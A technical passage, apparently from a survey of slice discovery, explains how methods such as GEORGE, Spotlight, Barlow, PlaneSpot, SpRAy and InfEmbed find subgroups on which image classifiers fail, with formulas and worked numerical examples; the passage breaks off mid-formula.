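*No Subclass Left Behind* found by visual inspection that k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. So did Gaussian mixtures, which model each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of points.

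Rare subclasses can be harder to find by clustering, which is a serious weakness because classifiers are also more likely to fail on them. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed 75% of the dolphin images from the training set. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the whole class of marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. When they removed 75% of the mountain images, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 71%, and accuracy on the class that contained them fell from 87% to 82%.

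### How GEORGE forms its clusters

*No Subclass Left Behind* introduces GEORGE, a method meant to find small clusters without a manually chosen k. It assumes that each image has several hidden attributes, such as a bird's species and the background behind it. Each combination of attributes is a subclass, and the class label depends on only some of the attributes. In an ideal feature space, each subclass would form its own bell-shaped cloud. If a trained network's features are close to this ideal, clustering the images in a class should approximately recover its subclasses.

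The design of the network affects how well its features separate the subclasses. Sohoni and colleagues compared two networks trained on handwritten digits, with the digits 0 to 4 under a single label. The features of a simple convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, separated the five digits well, but those of a fully connected network did not.

GEORGE first trains a classifier on the class labels as usual. It then records the penultimate-layer features of every image and handles each class separately after that.

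The next step reduces the features to a small number of dimensions with UMAP, which improved the clusters in the researchers' tests. UMAP is a method that tries to keep each point near its original neighbors. It finds the nearest neighbors of each image i in the full feature space and links i to each neighbor j with the strength

exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i),

where d_ij is the distance between the two images, ρ_i is the distance from i to its closest neighbor, and σ_i is a scale that adjusts to how crowded the area around i is. The closest neighbor always gets a strength of 1. UMAP then arranges the points in the smaller space so that strongly linked images are close together and unlinked images are apart.

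A small group of images can stand out in UMAP's output, even in a large class, if the images are mostly each other's neighbors. However, UMAP does not preserve distances reliably, so two groups that are far apart in the reduced space may have been close together in the original space.

GEORGE can also use a single number called the loss component. With two classes, this is the part of the feature vector perpendicular to the boundary between them. It rises and falls with the score that the network uses to make its prediction, so two subclasses with different accuracies must differ in this number. But images from several subclasses can be equally hard to classify and have similar scores, so clustering on this number alone could group images by difficulty instead of by subclass.

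#### Choosing and refining the clusters

To choose the number of clusters, GEORGE uses the silhouette score, which measures how well each image fits its cluster. For a given image, let a be the average distance to the other images in its cluster. Let b be the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The score is close to 1 if the image is much nearer to its own cluster than to any other, about 0 if it lies between two clusters, and negative if it is nearer to another cluster. GEORGE tries different values of k and compares the average score over all images. It chooses the other clustering settings in a similar way, so it needs no subclass labels.

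The average silhouette can overlook rare images for the same reason as k-means. In the example of bright, dark and rare images, the split by brightness averages 0.89, and the split that isolates the rare images averages only 0.65. Three clusters would score a perfect 1, but this improvement over 0.89 is small, and in real data the scatter within each group could easily hide it. The rare images stand out much more when scored separately. They average only 0.09 in the split by brightness, because they fit poorly in the cluster they share with half of the common images.

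GEORGE therefore over-clusters, dividing the class into more clusters than the silhouette score first suggested. This can separate a small group from a larger cluster, but it can also split a uniform group into arbitrary pieces. The classifier may have low accuracy on one of these pieces by chance, which would make its accuracy on the worst subclass look lower than it is. GEORGE uses a further criterion based on the silhouette score to filter out these spurious clusters, and keeps the small clusters that pass. The clusters can then serve as substitute subclass labels, either to measure the classifier's accuracy on each cluster or to retrain the classifier.

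Apart from the optional loss component, none of these steps uses the classifier's performance. GEORGE searches for groups that are distinct in feature space, and the classifier's performance on them is checked only afterwards.

### Four datasets with known subclasses

The researchers tested GEORGE on four datasets with subclass labels, which they withheld from the method and used only to judge the results.

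The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of land birds and water birds, which the classifier has to tell apart. In training, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background, so the background is a spurious cue. Classifiers often misclassify water birds on land and land birds on water.

CelebA is a collection of face images that the classifier sorts into blond and not blond. Only 6% of the blond faces are men's, and classifiers tend to classify these faces poorly.

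In undersampled MNIST, the classifier decides whether a handwritten digit is below 5. The researchers removed 95% of the 8s to create a rare subclass.

ISIC is a collection of photographs of skin lesions, which the classifier labels as benign or malignant. About half of the benign images contain a brightly colored patch, which makes them very easy to classify. ISIC is a real dataset that already contained this spurious cue, so it is probably the closest of the four to the problem a developer would face.

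For each difficult subclass, the researchers found the cluster that matched it best. Precision is the share of the cluster's images that belong to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass's images that are in the cluster. They trained several classifiers on each dataset, and each produced a cluster with at least the precision and recall in this table, measured on training images. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

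| Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Cluster's share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 (undersampled MNIST) | 1.2% | 0.81 | 0.80 | about 1% |
| Water birds on land (Waterbirds) | 5% | 0.15 | 0.95 | about 32% |
| Land birds on water (Waterbirds) | 5% | 0.30 | 0.93 | about 16% |
| Benign lesions without a patch (ISIC) | about 50% | 0.99 | 0.60 | about 30% |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 6% | 0.13 | 0.90 | about 42% |

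GEORGE isolated the 8s well, even though they were the rarest subclass. This may be because an 8 looks quite different from a 5, 6, 7 or 9, just as dogs do from the airplanes that shared their label in merged CIFAR-10. By contrast, a blond man and a blond woman have the same hair color, and the network only needs to detect hair color to predict the label.

The result for blond men is much weaker than its recall suggests. About 60 of 1,000 blond faces are men. The best-matching cluster contains about 54 of them, along with about 361 women. A random selection of the same size would include about 25 men, so the cluster roughly doubles their share. Someone looking at 20 faces from the cluster would see two or three men on average, compared with one or two in 20 faces from the whole class. They would probably not guess that sex was what distinguished the cluster.

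The cluster that contains nearly all the water birds on land has a similar problem, because about 85% of its images are of other water birds. Such a cluster can support a developer's existing suspicion that the background matters, but a developer without that suspicion would have to notice a background that appears in about one in seven images.

The researchers also chose the best cluster by comparing the clusters with the hidden subclass labels, which a developer would not have. A developer would have to choose by accuracy, and the cluster with the lowest accuracy may not be the one that best matches a real subclass.

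### Subclasses that nobody had labeled for the test

Recall was low on the skin lesions because GEORGE often split the images without a patch into two clusters. Together, the two clusters had precision and recall of at least 0.99, so the classifier's features separated lesions with and without a patch almost perfectly.

In 60% of the training runs, GEORGE found two distinct clusters of benign lesions without a patch. In one of them, 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for examination under a microscope. In the other, fewer than 7% had. Doctors had found the lesions in the first cluster harder to diagnose, and Sohoni and colleagues report that the classifier also did worst on this cluster.

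Of all the benign lesions without a patch, 49% had needed a biopsy. The percentages for the two clusters therefore imply that the first contained about 60% of these lesions and at least 94% of those that had needed a biopsy. This cluster came much closer to isolating a subclass than the one for blond men, and GEORGE produced it without any instruction to look for biopsies or any indication that the subclass existed. However, the researchers could recognize the subclass only because the dataset recorded how doctors had reached each diagnosis.

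The biopsy cluster did not appear in the other 40% of runs, which fits the finding that retrained networks often group the same images differently.

GEORGE also split the 7s in undersampled MNIST into two groups in 60% of runs. One group often consisted of 7s with a line through the middle, a handwriting style not included in the digit labels.

### Estimating the worst accuracy

Developers can use a classifier's accuracy on its worst cluster to estimate its accuracy on its worst subclass, even before anyone has identified that subclass. *No Subclass Left Behind* compared this estimate with the accuracy on the worst labeled subclass, using ordinarily trained classifiers. The results are percentages of correct predictions, except for ISIC, where they are AUCs.

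| Dataset | Overall | Worst cluster | Worst labeled subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 76.8 | 63.3 |
| CelebA | 95.7 | 59.1 | 41.1 |
| Undersampled MNIST | 98.2 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| ISIC, lesions without a patch | 0.956 | 0.894 | 0.920 |
| ISIC, lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.956 | 0.894 | 0.872 |

Accuracy on the worst cluster was higher than accuracy on the worst subclass by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and 18 on CelebA. Overall accuracy was a much poorer estimate, too high by 34 points on Waterbirds and almost 55 on CelebA. A developer who saw 59% accuracy on one cluster of blond faces would know that something was wrong, even without knowing that the classifier was right on only 41% of blond men.

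The researchers report that the cluster estimate's error was, on average, less than 40% of the overall figure's error. This average depends on which subclass represents the skin lesions. The numbers in the table give an average of about 34% if the comparison uses the biopsied lesions and about 46% if it uses all the lesions without a patch. Either way, the cluster estimate is considerably more accurate than the overall figure.

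Low precision explains why the estimate is usually too high. If a share p of a cluster belongs to the failing subclass, then

cluster accuracy = p × (accuracy on the subclass) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on the other images),

where both accuracies refer to images in the cluster. The easier images raise the average, and they raise it more when p is small.

The cluster for blond men probably contained blond faces that the classifier often misclassified for various reasons, and being male was only one of them. By the same formula, the classifier was right on only about 62% of the women in the cluster, and about four-fifths of the cluster's errors were on women. This estimate assumes that the cluster was the worst one, with an accuracy of 59.1%, that men also made up 13% of it among the test images, and that the classifier was right on 41.1% of those men. These assumptions may not hold exactly, but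 small departures from them would not change the conclusion much.

The size of the bias also depends on how common the subclass is in the test data. For the table, the researchers weighted the Waterbirds test images to match the training proportions, where only 5% of each class is on the unusual background. Without the weighting, those birds are much more common, and the worst cluster's accuracy was within 2 points of the worst subclass's true accuracy. A test set with more unusual cases can therefore give a better estimate even if the clustering does not improve.

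The estimate can also be too low. On undersampled MNIST, accuracy was 92.3% on the worst cluster and 93.9% on the 8s. This difference may be due to chance, since it is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 2.5 points in the cluster's accuracy. It could also be real, because a cluster of unusually written digits might be harder to classify than any of the ten labeled subclasses. Among the skin lesions, the worst cluster had a lower AUC than the lesions without a patch, but it gave a closer estimate of the AUC on the biopsied lesions, which was lower still. If the lesions without a patch had been the only known subclass, the estimate would have looked like an error.

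In theory, it is possible to estimate the performance on a subclass without bias even when it overlaps with others and no image clearly belongs to it. *No Subclass Left Behind* proves this by giving each image x in the class the weight

w(x, c) = P(x | subclass c) / P(x | class).

An image that is three times as likely in the subclass as in the class as a whole counts three times. Multiplying each image's loss by its weight and averaging over the class gives the subclass's average loss, because

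∫ P(x | class) × w(x, c) × loss(x) dx = ∫ P(x | subclass c) × loss(x) dx.

The same calculation works for the error rate if the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The difference between this weighted average and the ordinary average over the subclass's own images shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of images.

The weights are hard to find because they depend on unknown probabilities. They can be estimated if each subclass forms a distinct bell-shaped cloud in a feature space that the network has recovered. Real features may not have this shape, and when two subclasses overlap heavily, many different pairs of clouds can fit the data about equally well. In its experiments, GEORGE instead assigns each image to a single cluster, which avoids estimating the weights but does not remove the bias from low precision.

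## Searching the classifier's features for regions of high error

GEORGE makes almost no use of the classifier's mistakes when it forms clusters, so some clusters can reflect differences that have no effect on accuracy. Other methods use the mistakes from the start and search only for the parts of feature space where the classifier does badly, rather than for every subclass.

A developer could look through the misclassified images. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) uses a random sample of misclassified images as the baseline in a user study of slice discovery methods. The sample has an error rate of 100%, but its images probably have little else in common. A useful slice must also be coherent, meaning that a single description fits its images.

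### Moving a region to where the loss is highest

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, describe a method of the same name that searches for one failing region at a time. Its input is the penultimate-layer feature vector xᵢ and the loss ℓᵢ of each image. The region is a ball with a soft edge, centered on a point μ, and each image has the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0).

An image at the center has a weight of 1. The weight falls with distance and reaches 0 at a distance of 1/√τ, so a larger τ means a smaller region. Spotlight chooses μ and τ to

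maximize Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S.

The first expression is the weighted average loss in the region. The second sets a minimum size, S. Without it, the best region would be a tiny ball around the image with the highest loss.

The search starts with a region that covers the whole dataset and gradually shrinks the region, while a penalty keeps the total weight from falling below S. To find another region, Spotlight multiplies each image's loss by 1 − kᵢ/max(k) and searches again. The multiplication removes the losses at the center of the first region.

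The choice of S strongly affects which images the region covers. Suppose a class has 1,000 images, of which 20 form a tight group with an average loss of 2 and the rest have an average loss of 0.2, and suppose for simplicity that every image in the region counts fully. With S = 20, the region can cover exactly the failing group. With S = 100, it must include at least 80 other images, so the average loss drops to 0.56 and only one image in five belongs to the group. With S = 3, the region might cover just a few mislabeled images that happen to be close together. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the dataset. They saw no common theme in the smallest regions and found the largest too inclusive, so they chose 2% for images.

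Spotlight was tested on a ResNet-18 trained to predict the perceived gender of faces in FairFace, a collection of 100,000 photographs. The first five high-error regions it found contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The dataset's age and race labels, which Spotlight had not used, confirmed the demographic patterns. By contrast, the images with the highest individual losses were a mix of blurred, dark and badly framed faces.

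GEORGE produced six clusters from the same classifier, and d'Eon and colleagues saw little in common among the images in each of the three worst clusters apart from their label. Spotlight can combine images from different classes, but GEORGE clusters each class separately, so it could not have grouped profile views of men and women together.

On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the regions had much broader themes, such as people at work, tools, green plants and dogs. The themes had to be broad because each region needed a total weight of at least 1,000, or 2% of the images. No image can have a weight above 1, and each class has only 50 validation images, so every region had to include at least 20 classes. To find a subclass within one class, a developer would need to run Spotlight on that class alone.

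The results on 6,000 chest X-rays labeled as pneumonia or healthy were less convincing. Spotlight found images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both were also easy to notice among the images with the highest losses. The researchers had no expertise in radiology, so they could not tell whether the other regions had a medical theme.

The Spotlight paper also fitted 50 clusters to the features without using the losses. On both FairFace and ImageNet, the first Spotlight region had a higher average loss than any of these clusters. Spotlight maximizes average loss and ordinary clustering does not, so this result confirms that the search works as intended but is not evidence that the region is coherent.

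Spotlight's main weakness is that it uses a region of the same size and shape for every failing group. It also depends on the classifier's features to keep similar images together. d'Eon and colleagues warn that a Waterbirds classifier could learn to recognize only the background. Its features would then describe mostly backgrounds, and no region could separate the types of bird well.

### Decision rules on readable features

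Spotlight returns images, and a person has to work out what they have in common. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduces Barlow, which also returns a rule, such as "feature 1456 is below 0.364", and pictures that help a person interpret the feature.

A rule like this is useful only if individual features have recognizable meanings, which they rarely do in ordinary networks. One way to interpret a feature is to gradually change an image to raise the feature's value, then look at what changed. But in an ordinary network, tiny changes to many pixels can raise the value without visibly changing the image.

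Barlow avoids this problem by taking its features from an adversarially trained, or robust, network. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on each image x with label y. Adversarial training minimizes

the average over images of max loss(x′, y), where ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ.

Here x′ is an altered version of the image, and ρ limits the size of the alteration. The network has to classify even the worst altered version correctly, so it cannot depend on faint patterns that a small alteration would erase, and it learns features that respond to larger, more visible patterns. Raising one of these features often changes the image in a way people can recognize, such as strengthening the outline of a buckle.

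These features come from the classifier under study only if that classifier is robust. Singla and colleagues mostly examined an ordinary ResNet-50 and took the features from a separate robust network. A rule found this way identifies a property of the images that correlates with the errors, but the classifier's own features may not represent that property at all.

Barlow takes all the images with one label and marks each as correctly classified or misclassified. It can also take all the images with one predicted label, to study false positives. It keeps the 20 features with the highest mutual information with the errors and fits a decision tree to them. The tree divides the images by whether one feature is above or below a threshold, and can divide each part again, up to three times in total. The final groups are called leaves, and each leaf is a candidate slice. Barlow ranks them by

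importance = (errors in leaf / images in leaf) × (errors in leaf / errors in class).

The table shows three results for the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each from a single split. The two middle columns are calculated from the published error rates.

| Class | Images in the slice | Share of the class | Error rate in the rest of the class | Error rate in the slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hog | No pinkish animal | 38% | 12% | 68% |
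| Purse | No buckle | 47% | 21% | 42% |
| Tiger cat | No close-up of the face | 25% | 37% | 88% |

The descriptions are the researchers' interpretations of the features. A buckle is part of many purses, so the classifier may have given too much weight to a real feature of purses. Barlow cannot distinguish this from reliance on a spurious cue, and Singla and colleagues leave the judgment to the developer.

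The experiments used ImageNet's training images because there are about 1,300 per class. Classifiers usually make fewer errors on images they trained on, so the error rates on new images could be quite different. Barlow also chose each rule and measured its error rate on the same images, which makes the gaps look somewhat larger than they are. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap as large as the one for hogs, but deeper trees have more opportunities to isolate errors by luck. With one split, 60% of the 1,000 classes had a top-ranked leaf that contained at least a fifth of the class's errors and had an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the class average. With trees of depth three, the figure was 90%.

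Singla and colleagues also paid online workers to describe 1,200 features from the robust network. On average, the workers found more than 800 of them fairly easy to understand and were confident in their descriptions. But they could still describe the same feature very differently. For one feature that counted as easy, the five short descriptions were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face".

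The simplicity of the rules is also Barlow's main weakness. A short tree can isolate a group that stands out in one or two features, but it will miss a group that differs slightly in many. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They trained networks to detect squares in simple computer-generated pictures and deliberately mislabeled certain kinds of picture during training, so they knew where each network would fail. They counted a failing group as found if the slices with at least 80% of their images from that group together covered at least 80% of it. In a tuning test with 20 networks, trees of depth 3 found 7% of the groups and trees of depth 11 found 48%. However, a rule with eleven conditions is hardly readable, and readability is much of the reason for using a tree.

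### Clustering features and confidence together

Plumb and colleagues also introduced PlaneSpot, a method closer to ordinary clustering. Johnson and colleagues call it "error-aware clustering", a term they also apply to Domino, which uses another model's features.

PlaneSpot takes the images of one class and reduces their penultimate-layer features to two dimensions with scvis. This method, designed to identify cell types in biological data, combines the aim of t-SNE with a network that learns to compress the features and reconstruct them. PlaneSpot scales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class, h, multiplied by a chosen weight, w. Each image becomes a point with three coordinates,

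r = (s₁, s₂, w·h).

The third coordinate, confidence, can separate images that overlap on the two-dimensional map. For example, collapsed lungs with and without a drain might lie in the same part of the map, but with a typical confidence of 0.9 for those with a drain and 0.2 for those without. Clustering on the map alone would mix the two groups.

PlaneSpot then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the points as a sample from K overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The probability density at r is

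p(r) = π₁N(r; m₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(r; m_K, C_K),

where πⱼ is the share of images in cloud j, mⱼ is the cloud's center, and Cⱼ is a matrix that describes its width and tilt. The usual fitting algorithm starts with provisional clouds and calculates the probability that each image came from each cloud. It then updates every cloud's share, center and shape, using these probabilities as weights, and repeats the two steps until the fit stops improving. Unlike k-means, it can fit a small, dense cloud next to a large, diffuse one.

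Extra clouds almost always improve the fit, so PlaneSpot chooses their number with the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = q ln n − 2 ln L,

where n is the number of images, q is the number of values that the model has to estimate, and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The lowest BIC wins. In three dimensions, a cloud of any shape adds ten values: three for its center, six for its shape and one for its share. For a class of 1,000 images, another cloud must therefore raise ln L by more than 34.5. If the whole improvement came from a failing group of 20 images, each would have to become about 5.6 times as likely on average. For a group of five, the factor would be 1,000. Rare groups can therefore disappear at this step unless they are very distinct.

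PlaneSpot reduces the features first because describing a single cloud of any shape in 1,024 dimensions would take more than 525,000 values. In a test on 50 networks trained on the computer-generated pictures, PlaneSpot found 85% of the failing groups when it reduced the features to two dimensions and 53% when it reduced them to 16. Using t-SNE instead of scvis gave almost the same result.

#### The ranking rule

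PlaneSpot returns the clusters in order of

error rate × number of errors.

A cluster of 40 images with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10. A cluster of 200 images with 50 errors scores 0.25 × 50 = 12.5, so it ranks higher even though its error rate is half as high. A cluster of three images, all misclassified, scores only 3. The rule thus ranks failures that affect many images above small clusters with very high error rates. Barlow's importance score is this score divided by the number of errors in the class, so both rules rank the slices within a class in the same order.

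Favoring larger clusters can be a disadvantage. If both larger clusters came from a class of 1,000 images with 120 errors, the undivided class would score 0.12 × 120 = 14.4, more than either cluster. The rule is therefore suitable for ranking clusters but not for deciding how finely to divide a class. A broad cluster with a moderate error rate can also rank above a rare, severe failure.

#### Real images on the map

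Plumb and colleagues looked at the two-dimensional maps, colored by the classifier's confidence, for several classes of real photographs. On CelebA, the map separated blond men from blond women, which GEORGE's clusters had largely failed to do. It also showed a low-confidence group of blond women playing sports. For hogs, it separated pink animals from brown ones, in agreement with Barlow. For tiger cats, it showed a weak group of gray cats indoors, but not Barlow's group of images without a close-up of the face.

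In most of these classes, the researchers were looking for failures that earlier studies had reported, and a pattern is easier to see when you already know what to look for. They also examined ImageNet's "library" class, which a colleague had picked, and found that the classifier's confidence was low on exterior views and on pictures of a single bookshelf.

Previous work suggested that a classifier relied on people's hands to recognize tench, a freshwater fish, which would make it weak on tench that nobody was holding. The map suggested that the problem was underwater photographs instead. On 40 new images of each kind, the classifier recognized all 40 tench held by people, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those underwater. The samples are small, but the result for nets is hard to explain if the classifier relies on hands.

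People found all of these groups by reading the maps, and the automatic clustering might not have returned them. Frisbees without a dog or a person nearby appeared as scattered outliers, and photographs of ties without people were spread over several groups. On the computer-generated pictures, PlaneSpot found more of the failing groups than Spotlight or Barlow, but it often merged several into one cluster. Plumb and colleagues checked ten of the worst cases and could easily see the separate groups on the map in eight of them, so the merging usually came from the clustering step.

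### Balancing coherence and error

Spotlight, Barlow and PlaneSpot all have to balance the error rate of a slice against its coherence. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, put both into a single objective. Their method uses a pretrained external embedding instead of the classifier's features, but the objective makes the trade-off easy to see. It links each image to its nearest neighbors and selects a slice of limited size that maximizes

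(sum of the losses in the slice) + λ × (number of links within the slice).

With λ = 0, the result is simply the images with the highest losses. With a very large λ, it is the most tightly linked group, even if the classifier does well on it. An invented example with three possible slices of ten images shows how narrow the useful range can be:

| Possible slice | Sum of losses | Links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
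| Unrelated mistakes | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Coherent failing group | 10 | 60 | 10 + 60λ |
| Coherent easy group | 1 | 80 | 1 + 80λ |

The coherent failing group wins only if λ is between 0.33 and 0.45.

In Spotlight, the minimum size sets this balance indirectly. Plumb and colleagues tried four sizes on their 20 tuning networks. Spotlight found 49% of the failing groups with a minimum of 0.5%, 88% with 1% or 2%, and 48% with 4%. Although the averages for 1% and 2% were the same, how well Spotlight found broadly and narrowly defined groups differed considerably between the two.

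In PlaneSpot, the weight w controls how much the classifier's confidence influences the clusters. With w = 0, confidence has no influence, and a cluster can mix images that the classifier gets right with images it gets wrong. If confidence dominated the distances between points, a cluster could combine unrelated mistakes just because the classifier's confidence in them was similar. In the same tuning test, PlaneSpot found 57% of the failing groups with w = 0, 95% with 0.025, 88% with 0.05 and 87% with 0.1.

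Most of the gain came from including confidence at all, and the differences between the three positive weights are small for a test on 20 networks. There is also a mathematical reason to expect small differences. If the clouds in a Gaussian mixture can take any shape, stretching one axis does not change which mixture fits best. The size of a positive w then matters mainly because it can affect the algorithm's starting point and interact with any minimum width the software imposes on the clouds.

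A developer with a new classifier cannot tune these settings in the same way, because the tuning requires knowing the failing groups in advance. The developer can instead try several settings and inspect the slices, as d'Eon and colleagues did.

Even a well-chosen region has no description. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticizes slice discovery methods for this, arguing that their slices are regions of a latent space rather than concepts that people understand. *CB-SLICE* (2026) avoids the problem by studying networks that predict named concepts before they predict the class. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the scores for the concepts most involved in errors, so each coordinate of a slice is a named concept. The method works only for networks that predict concepts first.

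Searching for errors also distorts the error rate of the groups of images it finds. It can make a failure look worse than it is, whereas GEORGE's worst clusters usually made failures look milder. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. If a method returned only the other 10%, a developer could conclude that the classifier always fails on such images.

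Measuring the error rate on new images from the same region would remove the effect of chance, but it would not solve this problem. If a region lies entirely on the wrong side of the decision boundary, the classifier will misclassify every new image of the class that falls there, whatever the image shows. The error rate for zebras with people has to be measured on images chosen because they show zebras with people, wherever they lie in feature space.

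## Grouping images by what drove the prediction

The distance between two feature vectors weights every feature equally, but the final layer gives some features much more weight than others. Two images can therefore be far apart in feature space because of a difference that doesn't affect the prediction. They can also be close together and still get different scores if they differ slightly in a feature with a large weight.

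Suppose a network for detecting collapsed lungs has three features: air outside the lung, a visible tube and the brightness of the image. Their weights in the collapsed-lung score are 1, 1 and 0. A bright X-ray of a treated patient has feature values (2, 3, 8), a dark X-ray of another treated patient has (2, 3, 0), and a bright X-ray of an untreated patient has (2, 0, 8). The treated patients' X-rays have the same score but are 8 units apart, while the two bright X-rays are only 3 units apart, so a clustering algorithm would tend to group the images by brightness. Multiplying each feature by its weight changes the points to (2, 3, 0), (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 0). The treated patients' X-rays are now at the same point, and the untreated patient's X-ray is 3 units away.

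These products show how much each feature contributed to the score, but they explain only the last step of the calculation, and the features themselves may have no clear meaning. Several methods instead identify which pixels or training data affected a prediction, and group images on that basis.

### Clustering attribution maps

An attribution method gives each pixel a number that measures how much it raised or lowered the score, and the numbers form a heatmap over the image. One such method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backward through the network from the score to the pixels. It divides each neuron's share of the score among that neuron's inputs, roughly in proportion to what each contributed.

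A heatmap explains a single prediction. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, sensible heatmaps for some images do not show that the model avoids shortcuts on the rest, and going through thousands of them by eye would take too long. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, clustered the heatmaps instead. They call the method spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from people around him.)

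SpRAy computes a heatmap h for every image of interest and links each pair of heatmaps with a strength such as

Aᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

which is close to 1 for similar heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones. It then applies spectral clustering, which uses the matrix L = D − A, where D is a diagonal matrix of each heatmap's total link strength. If the heatmaps fell into k groups with no links between them, exactly k eigenvalues of L would be zero. Real groups always have some weak links, so they appear as k small eigenvalues followed by a jump. The size of the jump indicates how distinct the groups are, and its position suggests how many there are. The eigenvectors for the small eigenvalues give each heatmap new coordinates, in which a simple algorithm can separate groups of irregular shape. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) also uses these coordinates to draw two-dimensional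 maps with t-SNE or UMAP, so that a person can look for groups without relying on one choice of k.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which recreates the analysis, describes the model as a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that relies on statistics of small image patches. In the best-known result, the evidence for "horse" in some horse photographs lay on a source tag, a line of text that states where the picture came from. The heatmaps showed where this spurious cue was, so a person did not have to guess what the images had in common.

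The classifier was probably right about most of the horses with a tag, because the tag was correlated with the correct label. A search for high error rates would therefore have missed this group, just as it would miss collapsed lungs with a drain. The horses without a tag are the ones at risk of being misclassified. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, make the related objection that nothing in SpRAy should cause it to produce clusters with low accuracy. SpRAy can show that the classifier uses different evidence for different images, but a developer still has to measure the accuracy on each group.

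Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel also makes the groups depend on where the evidence is. If two heatmaps h₁ and h₂ highlight areas that do not overlap, the squared distance between them is ‖h₁‖² + ‖h₂‖², whether both highlight a chest drain or only one does. A tag that is always in the same corner is therefore much easier to find this way than a drain that can lie anywhere in the chest. Reducing the resolution makes small shifts matter less. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) downsamples brain scans and their heatmaps before clustering, mainly to save computation, and then averages the heatmaps in each cluster.

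There is some evidence that heatmaps reveal groups that the images alone do not. Lapuschkin and colleagues also analyzed networks that played the Atari games Breakout and Video Pinball, and found that clustering the heatmaps separated important phases of play more clearly than clustering the game frames. However, they compared the heatmaps with raw images, not with the networks' features.

#### Class Introspection

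In *Class Introspection*, Kage and Andreadis (2021) used attribution to look for unlabeled subclasses. For every pixel, they calculated a Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much the pixel contributed to the prediction. They then took all the images the classifier had assigned to one class, reduced their attribution maps to five dimensions and clustered them with DBSCAN. DBSCAN joins points that lie within a chosen distance, ε, of each other and treats isolated points as noise, so it does not require the number of clusters in advance.

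On MNIST, Kage and Andreadis gave two digits the same label and trained a small fully connected network, which was 97.92% accurate when the merged digits were 1 and 8. DBSCAN split the merged class into two main clusters. Clustering the raw pixels did not separate 1 from 8, but it did separate 0 from 1. The published plot of the successful split is labeled as digits 0 and 1, so it shows a pair that raw pixels could already separate. Kage and Andreadis ran all 45 pairs but give no overall score, so the success rate is unknown.

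The study did not compare attribution maps with the network's own features, so even a high success rate would not show whether the maps separate subclasses better. Merged digits are also an easy case, like the merged CIFAR-10 classes, whose features already separated well. Kage and Andreadis say that the method is not suited to more complex images like those in CIFAR or ImageNet, partly because it flattens each map into a list and loses the arrangement of the pixels. The result also depends heavily on ε, and a poor choice puts the whole class into one cluster or marks most of it as noise.

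Grouping images by predicted class also makes failures harder to find. If the classifier misses a collapsed lung, the X-ray ends up among the images predicted as healthy. A developer who examined only the images predicted as collapsed lung would never see it.

### Clustering by influence from the training data

Attribution maps show which pixels affected a prediction but not why the network learned to use them. Wang and colleagues trace predictions back to the training images instead. Their method, InfEmbed, is based on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test image would change if one training image were missing and the network trained again. For a training image z′ and a test image z, the influence is

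I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L describes how the loss on an image changes with each of the network's weights, and the Hessian H describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights.

The formula is easiest to follow for a network with a single weight. Let g′ and g be the slopes of the loss for the training image and the test image, and let n be the number of training images. At the end of training, the slopes of all the training images sum to zero. Removing this training image leaves a total slope of −g′, so the weight moves by about g′/(nH) to reach the new minimum. The loss on the test image then changes by about gg′/(nH). The influence formula leaves out the factor 1/n, which is the same for every training image. Influence is positive if removing the training image would raise the loss on the test image, meaning the training image helped, and negative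 if the image did harm.

Each test image has one influence value for every training image. Wang and colleagues call this list the image's influence explanation, and they consider two mistakes to have the same cause if their lists are similar. With ImageNet, each list would have more than a million entries, so InfEmbed compresses them. It approximates H⁻¹ by MΛ⁻¹Mᵀ, where M holds a small number of directions and Λ is a diagonal matrix of their curvatures. It then gives each image the vector

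μ(z) = Λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z),

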